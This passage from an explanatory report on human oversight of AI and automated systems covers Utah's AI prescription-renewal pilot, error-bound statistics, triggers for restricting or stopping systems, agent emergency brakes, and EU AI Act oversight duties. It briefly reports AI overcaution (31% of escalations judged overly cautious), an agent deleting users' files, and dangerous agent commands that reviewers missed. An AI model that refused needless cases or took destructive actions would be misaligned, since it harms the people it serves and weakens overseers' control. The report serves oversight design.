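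Doctronic's 91% would fail all these tests. Its 97% would pass the 95% mark but fail Legion's. The pilots do different work, so they may need different marks, but the comparison shows how much the outcome depends on choices a deployer could make after seeing the results, such as using the 97% figure or not counting requests for more information as disagreements. Writing down both the measure and the mark beforehand removes the temptation to choose them to fit the results.

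The marks are also stricter than a deployer might expect. If two competent physicians agree only 91% of the time, a perfect system would probably fail a test that requires 98% agreement. It is better to agree on what counts as a serious error, have independent people judge the disputed cases, and limit the number of serious errors.

### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers check n cases and find no serious errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a system that fails once in 200 cases will often get through 100 without failing. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

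(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

The 3/n bound assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only a share c of them, they find an error in a given case with probability cp instead of p, and the bound becomes 3/(cn). If they catch half the errors, for example, the bound doubles.

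| Cases with no serious error found | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

If Nolla's first 100 patients produced no serious error, up to three in every 100 later prescriptions could still contain one. That rate may be tolerable for a skin cream, whose worst common effect is a rash, but it would be far too high for a blood thinner. If physicians caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers who approved an AI agent's commands did, the error rate could still be almost 9% after 250 renewals in which the physicians found none.

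The council can also use the formula to work out how many cases it needs. If it wants serious errors below 0.5% and seeded test cases suggest that its caseworkers catch 60% of such errors, it needs 3/(0.6 × 0.005), or 1,000 clean cases. With 4,000 self-employed applicants a year, that would take about three months.

The number of relevant cases is often smaller than the total. Requiring the AI to miss no hard stops is a weak test if few patients have one. If ten of Nolla's first 100 patients were pregnant or had another excluded condition, and the AI stopped all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients. (The shortcut would give 30%, but the exact formula is better with so few cases.) The company could test this without risk by having actors or software play several hundred excluded patients.

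Patients who renew several medicines cause a similar problem. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If the AI has misunderstood a patient's kidney disease, all three renewals may be wrong for the same reason, so 250 prescriptions from 100 people are weaker evidence than 250 from 250 people. This problem arose when the requirement changed from counting patients to counting prescriptions. Utah could require both counts, with 250 different patients in each medication group.

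### One error, and the temptation to start again

If reviewers find one serious error, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The council would then need almost 1,600 cases, instead of 1,000, to meet the same standard. It should decide in advance whether it would extend the trial or stop it if this happens.

The organization should not keep fixing problems and restarting the count until a run comes out clean. A system with a true error rate of 2% has a 13% chance of getting through 100 cases without an error. Over five attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 51%, even if the fixes achieved nothing. A restart is fair after a real repair, but the organization should record every attempt and require more cases in later ones.

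### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that renewing a prescription gives a doctor the chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works, so it is not just a clerical task. They warned that patients who miss that chance may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

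Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also supported the call for suspension. The American Medical Association said that taking physicians out of the process "poses serious risks", as The Gentle Light reports.

The state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that they could change or cancel the pilot at any time. That is a good answer for phase one if the physicians read the cases carefully, but it doesn't address the board's main worry, the later phases, in which a physician reviews renewals only afterwards or not at all.

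The state's second reply addresses the medical argument more directly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts that a patient's full medical record contains laboratory results and diagnoses that the dispensing record lacks, and that this information matters most for the chronic illnesses Doctronic treats. It adds that ordinary practice is often no better, since covering doctors approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills without reaching the prescriber.

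The office therefore recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and would record the reasons if they declined. It rejected a strict requirement partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the service might help them most. The argument is fair, but it rests on a comparison with hurried care, and a state designing a new service could also set a higher standard.

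The board's members and other critics improved the pilot. After public comments from the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It also proposed asking patients about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner, with a physician's visit at about day 90. Flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, are no longer on the list. The state had consulted medical experts before launch, but it would have heard these concerns sooner if it had also asked the board. It has since set up a joint working group with the board, which now sees new proposals before approval.

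Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised two other problems. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she saw no plan for an independent evaluation and noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. The state later began an independent review and proposed deleting the clause that ruled out malpractice claims. Her warning about "scope creep" is harder to address. She argues that once people have accepted a system, its supplier may be able to change it a great deal without facing the same scrutiny again.

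### When old evidence no longer counts

After physicians called 31% of the escalations by Doctronic's AI overly cautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would help patients who now wait unnecessarily. But the 91% came from a cautious version that passed its doubtful cases to a physician. A less cautious version would decide some of those cases itself, and nobody has measured how well it would do. The office said it wasn't "rushing" to see less caution.

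A deployer doesn't have to start from nothing after every change. It can gather new evidence where the old evidence no longer applies:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or new instructions | Run it on stored cases, then review a fixed number of live cases before they take effect |
| A setting that makes the system approve more | Full review of the cases that the old setting would have escalated |
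| A new drug or type of claim | Full review from the beginning, for that group only |
| New users, such as a second region or language | Full review until that group has enough cases of its own |
| Longer-lasting decisions, such as 90 days of medicine instead of 30 | Follow-up for as long as harm could take to appear |

Stored cases take little effort to use, but they work less well for a system that conducts interviews. A new version may ask questions that an old transcript doesn't answer.

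Early users can also differ from later ones. According to the memorandum, Utah doesn't know what kind of people choose to renew a prescription through an AI. If the first few hundred are mostly healthy and comfortable with computers, their results are weaker evidence of how the system would work for an 80-year-old with five prescriptions. Comparing the users' ages and conditions with those of the state's patients would show whether this is a problem.

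Some harms are too rare or too slow to appear for a pilot of this size to detect reliably. If a drug combination seriously injures one patient in 10,000, there would be only about a 12% chance of seeing such an injury even if all 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases took it. A diuretic may disturb a patient's blood salts over several months, so a two-week review of 250 renewals would end before anyone noticed. Reviewing more cases won't reveal either harm in time, so the deployer has to exclude such drugs, require a blood test, or leave their renewal to a physician, however good the other figures look.

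### Driverless permits in California

California also widens the autonomy of driverless vehicles in stages. Under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, and then with nobody at the wheel, before it may offer them to the public. Light vehicles must cover at least 50,000 miles in each testing stage, and heavy trucks at least 500,000. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

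Each permit covers particular kinds of road, speeds and weather, so a company that wants to drive in a new area or in fog has to apply again. The DMV can also suspend or withdraw a permit. Utah similarly separates medications into groups, and success with one group doesn't count towards another.

The 50,000-mile minimum is too low to show that a company's cars cause as few deaths as human drivers. By the rule of three, driving that far without a death is still consistent with a rate of up to six deaths per 100,000 miles, whereas American drivers cause a little over one per 100 million. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least that safe, which is too many to require at any test stage. Testing for 50,000 miles can reveal common faults, such as braking for shadows. Better evidence about serious crashes comes from large fleets after deployment,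 so a regulator has to keep collecting data after granting the last permit.

California can count collisions, which are visible at once. Utah relies on physicians' opinions instead, because a bad prescription may do harm months later, in a patient who never connects the two. Utah therefore has more reason to move slowly through the stages.

### Autonomy that widens without a decision

Many systems gain autonomy without any such procedure. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, which found that people with about 750 sessions ran it on full automatic approval roughly twice as often as newer users. The rise was gradual, which Anthropic attributes to trust building steadily.

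The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew steadily, without the jumps at new model releases that one might expect if users were responding to evidence about each model. This pattern is consistent with users getting used to the tool, although Anthropic also mentions more ambitious tasks and product improvements. A developer may be right to trust the tool more after 750 sessions, but sessions in which nobody looked for errors don't count as clean cases under the rule of three.

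Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. But its researchers acknowledge that these users may have been doing harder work that needed more correction. The study also compares people at different levels of experience, so both trends may partly reflect who kept using Claude, since people who had a bad early experience, such as Claude deleting their files, may have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

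By the summer, users were doing much of this loosening in their own settings. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had rules letting Claude run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly as much. The share of users with a rule for shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

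These users' companies may never have decided to widen the agent's autonomy. Each user removed one irritating prompt, and no single click looked like a decision about the agent's scope. A manager who asked whether the company had given the agent more autonomy might truthfully be told no.

A supplier can also widen a system's autonomy. On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier approves most actions, the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users who had set their own default kept it, and administrators of enterprise accounts were to receive an email first. The change may well have made the average user safer, because people catch few dangerous commands. But if a firm had promised its customers that staff approve each action, the new default could have broken that promise without the firm changing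 anything itself.

A few simple measures make this kind of drift visible. Permissions can expire after 30 days unless somebody renews them. Administrators can fix the default mode for the whole organisation so a supplier's update doesn't change it. The scope owner can get a monthly count of broad rules and of sessions without checks, and treat a rise in either as a proposal to widen the system's autonomy, which requires evidence like any other such proposal.

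Review can also lapse while the formal stage stays the same. If Doctronic's physicians began approving renewals without opening them, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with denials, the pilot would officially still be in phase one but have less oversight than in phase three. Seeded test cases would expose this, and Utah could ask for the results of those tests alongside the agreement rate.

### Waiting too long and widening too soon

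Delaying wider autonomy can also harm people, though they are harder to identify. Utah's memorandum cites estimates that link about 125,000 American deaths a year to not taking medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes roughly 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including cost and missing refills. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months to see a doctor. If an AI can renew a blood pressure prescription in minutes, a state that blocks it for safety reasons may cause deaths.

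That is a strong argument for running the pilot but a much weaker one for moving it to phase two. Patients in phase one can already do the AI's interview at any hour, and a physician then approves the renewal. Ending that approval would save the physician's time and shorten the wait for the pharmacy, and only those gains count in favor of phase two. Three months into the pilot, the state had no robust evidence on benefits.

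Suppose the service grows to 10,000 renewals a month, each review takes three minutes, 0.5% of renewals contain a serious error, and physicians catch half of those errors. Reviewing every renewal would then take 500 hours a month and catch 25 serious errors, or one for every 20 hours. Physicians might do more good by spending those hours on patients who have no doctor. If the error rate were 0.05%, catching each error would take 200 hours, and the case for moving to the next phase would be much stronger. Phase one is largely meant to find out which error rate is closer to the truth.

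Anthropic argues that people already lose a good deal by being cautious with agents. It describes a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that the staff lost little by stepping in less. But the figures come from expert users at the company that makes the product, and success on a task doesn't rule out damage elsewhere.

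The two mistakes also differ in how easily a deployer can correct them. A council that waits too long can widen the scope next month, with more evidence. If it widens the scope too soon, it may be responsible for evictions, and its staff may have moved to other jobs. This favours waiting when the possible harm is severe and evidence is still coming in quickly. It doesn't justify waiting forever, because full review gets worse with time. Physicians who have approved 2,000 correct renewals will probably read the next one less carefully.

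People also find ways around a restriction that seems pointless. Before the software company Gusto adopted auto mode, constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. If a deployer won't let a system do more low-risk work without approval, its staff may quietly remove the approval requirement for all work, including high-risk work.

Widening autonomy for one group of cases at a time reduces both risks. Utah could move allergy tablet renewals to review after the fact once 250 patients have renewed them without a serious error, while a physician still approves every blood thinner renewal. The office should also set a deadline for deciding on each group, so that a group stays in phase one only if someone has judged the evidence too weak.

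## Restricting autonomy or stopping the system

A deployer needs several ways to cut back a system's autonomy, and it should decide in advance what evidence would trigger each. The council's director of housing, for example, may have good evidence for letting the system decide applications from self-employed people, but find six months later that it gets many of them wrong. Switching the whole system off would end those errors, but it would also delay payments to thousands of tenants whose cases the system handles well.

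### Five ways to restrict a system

| Restriction, from mildest to strongest | Evidence that suits it | Example at the Dublin insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Review a larger share of cases | Errors have risen slightly, and nobody knows why | Staff check 600 settled claims a week instead of 200 |
| Remove a tool or a type of case | The errors cluster in one group | People decide every claim involving a failed airline |
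| Return to prior approval | The errors are spread widely, and reviewers can spot them | No payment or refusal goes out until a handler approves it |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The errors began with an update, and the older version has a good record | The insurer reinstalls last month's software |
| Stop the service | One more error could do grave harm, or nobody can see what the system is doing | Handlers settle all claims by hand |

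A deployer doesn't have to work through these in order. A system that has just emailed a customer's medical records to an airline should lose its access to email within the hour, even if its other work is excellent.

Checking more claims after the insurer has settled them mostly provides evidence rather than preventing harm, because customers have already received their decisions. Requiring approval before settlement can prevent harm, but only from the errors reviewers catch. If the insurer's claims handlers did as badly as the testers who refused only 13.6% of an agent's dangerous commands, it would be safer to stop using the system for the affected claims.

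Since 2026, California's rules for driverless cars have let the state's DMV impose graded restrictions on a company's fleet size, locations, speed and the weather its cars can drive in, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. On 11 November, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to keep the company's driverless cars off freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another Waymo car then drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were slowing traffic.

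Waymo went further than the order and took its cars off freeways in every other market. It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, with the freeway ban as a temporary remedy while it works on a permanent one. The cars still carry passengers on city streets. This restriction fits the evidence well because the errors clustered on one kind of road. It also came before any of the closed-lane incidents had caused a collision or injury.

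It might have come earlier, though. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The November halt was also the company's second on California's freeways that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). When a problem recurs after a fix, the deployer should demand more evidence that the next fix works than it did for the last one.

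### What should trigger a restriction

A trigger is an event or measurement that requires a named person to act or makes software act automatically. For example, Claude Code's auto mode automatically hands decisions back to the user after actions are repeatedly blocked.

A single severe event is enough to justify restricting or stopping the system if it exposes a weakness that would recur in similar cases. Every copy of the system has the same weakness, so the damage isn't limited to one set of files, as it would be with a careless caseworker.

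A change in inputs gives the earliest warning, because a deployer can see it before anyone knows whether the answers were wrong. If one luggage claim in 1,000 normally lacks a baggage report, and this week one in 50 does, the insurer should send those claims to people for review without waiting for complaints.

Reviewer overload is also a reason to restrict the system. Slowing the intake of new cases is safer than the tempting alternative of raising the escalation threshold, which gives the system more autonomy when people are least able to watch it. Waymo, for example, could have slowed its intake when the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed its remote assistants.

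Loss of monitoring is the easiest trigger to overlook. If the logs stop arriving, or nobody has time to check the weekly sample, reported errors fall to zero and the system appears to be doing well. A deployer should therefore treat missing data as a reason to restrict the system until the data return.

### Setting a limit on weekly errors

Suppose the Dublin insurer's system settles 2,000 luggage claims a week by itself, and staff thoroughly investigate a random 200 of them. Normally 2% of the settlements are wrong, so the sample contains four errors on average. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 5%, the sample would contain ten errors on average.

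The number of errors found varies by chance, so the insurer could find seven in either a normal week or one with faulty software. It has to choose how many errors should make it return to prior approval for a week. A week of prior approval costs €10,000, at €5 for each of the 2,000 reviews. A week with the faulty software costs €30,000, because it produces 60 extra wrong settlements at €500 each.

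| Errors in the sample that trigger prior approval | False stops a year | Average time a faulty update runs | Yearly cost with one faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 1.1 weeks | €144,000 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.5 weeks | €56,000 |
| 13 | 1 in 70 years | 4.8 weeks | €144,000 |

(The figures use the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for rare, independent events, and assume that the investigators find every error.)

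With a limit of six, the insurer returns to prior approval about once a month by chance alone, so staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. With a limit of 13, false alarms almost never happen, but a faulty update causes about 290 extra wrong settlements before anyone acts.

The best limit depends on how much harm a fault does. If each faulty week did ten times as much harm, a limit of six would be better than a limit of nine, despite all the false stops.

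The insurer can also use a milder response at the tight limit, having staff investigate another 200 claims from the same week once the first sample reached six errors. They would find about four more errors if the first sample was unlucky, and about ten if the software is faulty. The insurer would require prior approval only if the first sample reached nine errors or the second sample was also bad.

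### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A weekly count is too slow for a system that acts thousands of times a second. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, failed to stop its order router, SMARS, quickly enough. SMARS was automated software with no AI, but the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, documented the failure well in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

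From 27 July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, which still held a function called Power Peg that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Nobody checked the technician's work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

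When the market opened at 9:30, the old function began filling 212 customer orders over and over because it could no longer tell when an order was complete. Senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

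The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function, Power Peg, on those servers too and made the problem worse. A rollback is safe only if somebody knows that the older version still works, and Knight had not retested Power Peg after changing part of it in 2005.

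Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Stopping the orders didn't end the damage, because the firm still held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It ultimately lost over $460 million on them. Within a year, Knight's parent company combined with another firm, GETCO.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build such a control. It also had a warning in October 2011, when leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million, but it changed only the system involved. An automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have halted the trading even if nobody understood the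 fault.

### Who may stop the system, and who may restart it

Where software can't make the decision, a person needs stop authority, the recognised power to halt the system without further permission. In the council's inventory, the duty manager has this authority at any hour. Caseworkers could have a narrower version that lets them pause automatic decisions on one type of application until the duty manager has looked at it.

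People who have the power to stop a system may still be slow to use it. A stop causes immediate, visible problems, such as late payments and angry calls, and everybody knows who caused them. If the stop was right, nobody can point to the harm it prevented. Engineers may also delay a stop because they keep believing that a fix is only minutes away.

Written authority to stop the system helps only if the organisation accepts false stops. At a limit of nine errors, the Dublin insurer should expect about one false stop a year. If a director reprimands the duty manager for it, the manager will wait for stronger evidence next time, which has much the same effect as raising the limit. Regular drills would also help, because a manager who has practised stopping the system knows what happens next.

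Someone other than the person who stopped the system should have the power to restart it. The person who stopped it hears complaints from people the stop has inconvenienced, and can end the complaints by switching the system back on. A manager with processing targets has a similar reason to hurry. Restarting also widens the system's autonomy, so it needs the same kind of evidence as any other widening.

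If only a committee that meets monthly can restart the system, this separation will make the duty manager hesitate even longer before stopping it. The council could require the director of housing to decide within one working day whether to restart the system, restart it with limits, or keep it off. If the director misses the deadline, the system stays off and the decision passes to the chief executive.

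### Cruise's suspended permits

In California, the regulator can hold the power to restrict driverless cars and to stop them from operating. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

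Cruise met the DMV the next day and showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped. The company did not disclose that the car then moved again, according to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), and the department heard about it from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, citing both the car's behaviour and the missing information.

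The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension of Cruise's driverless permits and required the company to satisfy the department before getting them back. Cruise could request a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force meanwhile. The company could still test cars with a safety driver ready to take over, which left it a way to gather evidence.

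The DMV had tried a milder restriction first. After an earlier incident involving a fire truck, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, InsideEVs reports. Halving a fleet should roughly halve the number of accidents during an investigation, but it doesn't make any individual car safer.

Although the suspension took effect immediately, it came 22 days after the accident. If the DMV had seen the full video at the first meeting, it might have acted about ten days sooner. A body with the power to stop a system therefore needs direct access to recordings and logs, because a company that fears a suspension has a reason to show only part of them.

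### Waymo's school-bus recall

The school district in Austin, Texas, asked for Waymo's cars to be kept off the road while pupils travelled to and from school, but it had no power to order this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys software that makes some cars drive on after stopping for a school bus |
| 22 September | The first known incident occurs |
| 17 October | NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opens an investigation |
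| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

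Waymo described the fault in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. The new software sometimes wrongly calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, so the car moved on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

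Waymo had already installed the fix, so the recall didn't take any cars off the road, ABC7 News reported in *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025). Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) lists the hours when the district asked Waymo not to drive. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. Waymo declined to stop. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

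Waymo had a serious argument against a halt. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at dealing with school buses. If so, a halt that moved passengers into human-driven cars could have made pupils less safe. Human drivers do pass school buses, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus that the Waymo car did.

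But the district told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November after the update. By late January it had documented 23, and Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had also asked Waymo not to offer rides at pick-up and drop-off times. Most of the incidents NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it.

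Waymo also had options between full service and none. The fault had appeared only with the new software, so in October the company could have considered returning to the earlier release, though it would have lost the new version's improvements. In November it could have put safety drivers in its Austin cars during the roughly eight hours that the district named. Passengers would still have had rides, and Waymo could have tested the fix with someone on board to brake. Given the reports of further incidents, that would have been better than refusing.

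Both committees that decided what to do belonged to Waymo, while the risk fell on pupils. A deployer in this position could let an outside body, such as the school district, stop the system only in the places and during the hours that body is responsible for. The district might misuse that power or be too cautious, so each stop could expire after two weeks unless a regulator extended it.

### What happens after a stop

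A deployer also has to design the fallback state, which is what the system and the service do once autonomy is withdrawn. A driverless car that stops where it is can block an ambulance. Pulling over is usually better, but in the Cruise accident it may have further injured the pedestrian, who was under the car. The right fallback depends on the situation around the car, so a single rule won't be safe everywhere.

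California's new rules deal with part of this. A company has two minutes after an emergency message to direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). It must also tell emergency services how to remove a vehicle from the road.

Stopping a benefits system causes less visible harm. The housing council receives about 770 applications a week. Suppose the system decides 460 of them without a caseworker, and a caseworker would need 45 minutes to decide each one. Stopping the system would then add 345 hours of work a week, enough for about ten full-time caseworkers. If the council can spare only four, the backlog grows by roughly 270 households a week, and after a month more than 1,000 are waiting for money to pay their rent.

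The council could prepare for this in several ways:

- It keeps paying existing claimants the last amount it confirmed.
- It pays new applicants a provisional sum if their documents look complete, and corrects it later.
- Caseworkers start with tenants who face eviction.
- Staff from other departments train for the work and practise it twice a year.
- The supplier's contract guarantees access to the files while the system is off.

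Provisional payments will sometimes go to people who don't qualify, and the council may not get all of that money back. Being able to stop the system means accepting some of these losses. A council with no spare staff and no provisional payments may keep a faulty system running because stopping it would be worse, even if its policy gives someone the authority to stop it.

### An emergency brake for agents

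In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should assume any advanced model they deploy could be compromised, and that an authorised person should therefore always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

Nadella argues that engineers could trace a fault in older software to a particular piece of code, but can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He compares a model to a powerful employee, who may make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control without being malicious. Companies already restrict such employees' access and record what they do. He wants the same controls for models, placed outside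 the model itself.

Microsoft sells software for managing AI systems, so it would benefit if companies took this advice, but the advice about outside controls is sound. Cancelling an agent's passwords and access to tools doesn't depend on the agent receiving and following an instruction to stop.

A sudden stop can still leave a task half finished, and the harm can depend more on the order of the steps than on how fast the stop button works. Suppose the council's agent is moving 400 tenants to a new payment system by cancelling each old payment and setting up a new one. If it cancels all the old payments first and somebody then presses the button, 400 tenants will get no rent money. If it finishes switching each tenant before starting the next, a stop leaves at most one tenant without a payment.

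The council could have two ways to stop the agent. A pause lets it finish the current tenant's case but start no others, which suits a fault that will do little harm before the case is finished. An immediate cut removes all of the agent's access, which suits a fault where the current action is dangerous, such as sending bank details to a stranger. Whoever stops the agent needs to know which of the two they are using.

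Neither kind cancels what the agent has already sent. An email may be waiting in a queue, a payment may have reached the bank, and a second agent may be carrying out instructions from the first. The agent's tools should therefore record each step, and how to reverse it if possible, in a log that the agent can't alter. After a stop, a named person works through that log, cancels what is still pending and phones any tenant whose payment is missing. The council can rehearse this with invented tenants, stopping the agent at a different step each time.

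## Writing an oversight commitment that can be checked

An outsider can check a commitment to human oversight only if some evidence could show that the deployer broke it. "A human reviews all significant decisions" fails that test because the deployer can decide afterwards which decisions were significant, and a clerk who clicks "approve" without opening the file has arguably reviewed the case. Laws on human oversight have some of the same gaps, though several are more precise than most companies' promises.

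### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. A system that decides who gets housing benefit would also count if a city in the EU used it. The Dublin insurer's luggage system probably wouldn't count, because the only insurance uses the Act lists are pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies.

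Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a deployer from these duties, because the Commission counts a system as high-risk whether or not a person takes part in its decisions (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what a provider must make possible:

| Clause | Requirement | Possible test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
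| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it runs | Give trained staff cases with known errors | How many errors they must catch |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and rights | Match each known risk to a measure | How much risk may remain |
| 14(3) | Measures fit the risk, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | Check that each measure exists and has an owner | What counts as a good fit |
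| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Simulate a malfunction | How soon they must notice |
| 14(4)(b) | They can stay aware of automation bias | Compare their decisions with and without wrong advice | Whether awareness is enough if decisions don't improve |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | Ask them to explain real outputs | How well they must do |
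| 14(4)(d) | They can disregard, override or reverse the output | Try it from an ordinary reviewer's account | Whether their employer discourages it |
| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Run a drill | Which state is safe |
| 14(5) | Two people separately confirm a biometric match | Look for two confirmations in the log | How independent they were |

Article 14(4) only requires that overseers be "enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could therefore satisfy 14(4)(d) with a working override button that nobody ever presses. The word "effectively" in 14(1) may require more, but the Act gives no number.

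The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer:

| Clause | Requirement | Possible test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26(1) | Follow the provider's instructions | Compare them with daily practice | What to do if they are vague |
| 26(2) | Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | Ask for names, training records and written powers | Whether "support" includes enough time |
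| 26(4) | Use relevant, representative input data where the deployer controls it | Compare the data with the people affected | How close the match must be |
| 26(5) | Monitor the system; suspend it and tell the provider and authorities if its use may present a risk | Compare the dates of the first warning, the report and the suspension | When a warning becomes a reason to act |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs for at least six months | Ask for one from five months ago | Whether logs show what the reviewer read |
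| 26(7), 26(11) | Tell workers and the people affected about the system | Ask for the notice | How much it must say about the review |

Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. The other paragraphs require public bodies to use only registered systems, and police to get authorisation before searching recordings for a suspect's face. They also require deployers to use the provider's information in their data protection assessments and to cooperate with regulators.

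These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. It delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system already on the market by 2 December 2027 is exempt unless somebody substantially modifies it later, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that buys a system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before it must comply with Article 26.

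The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the change. It also softens a separate training duty, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

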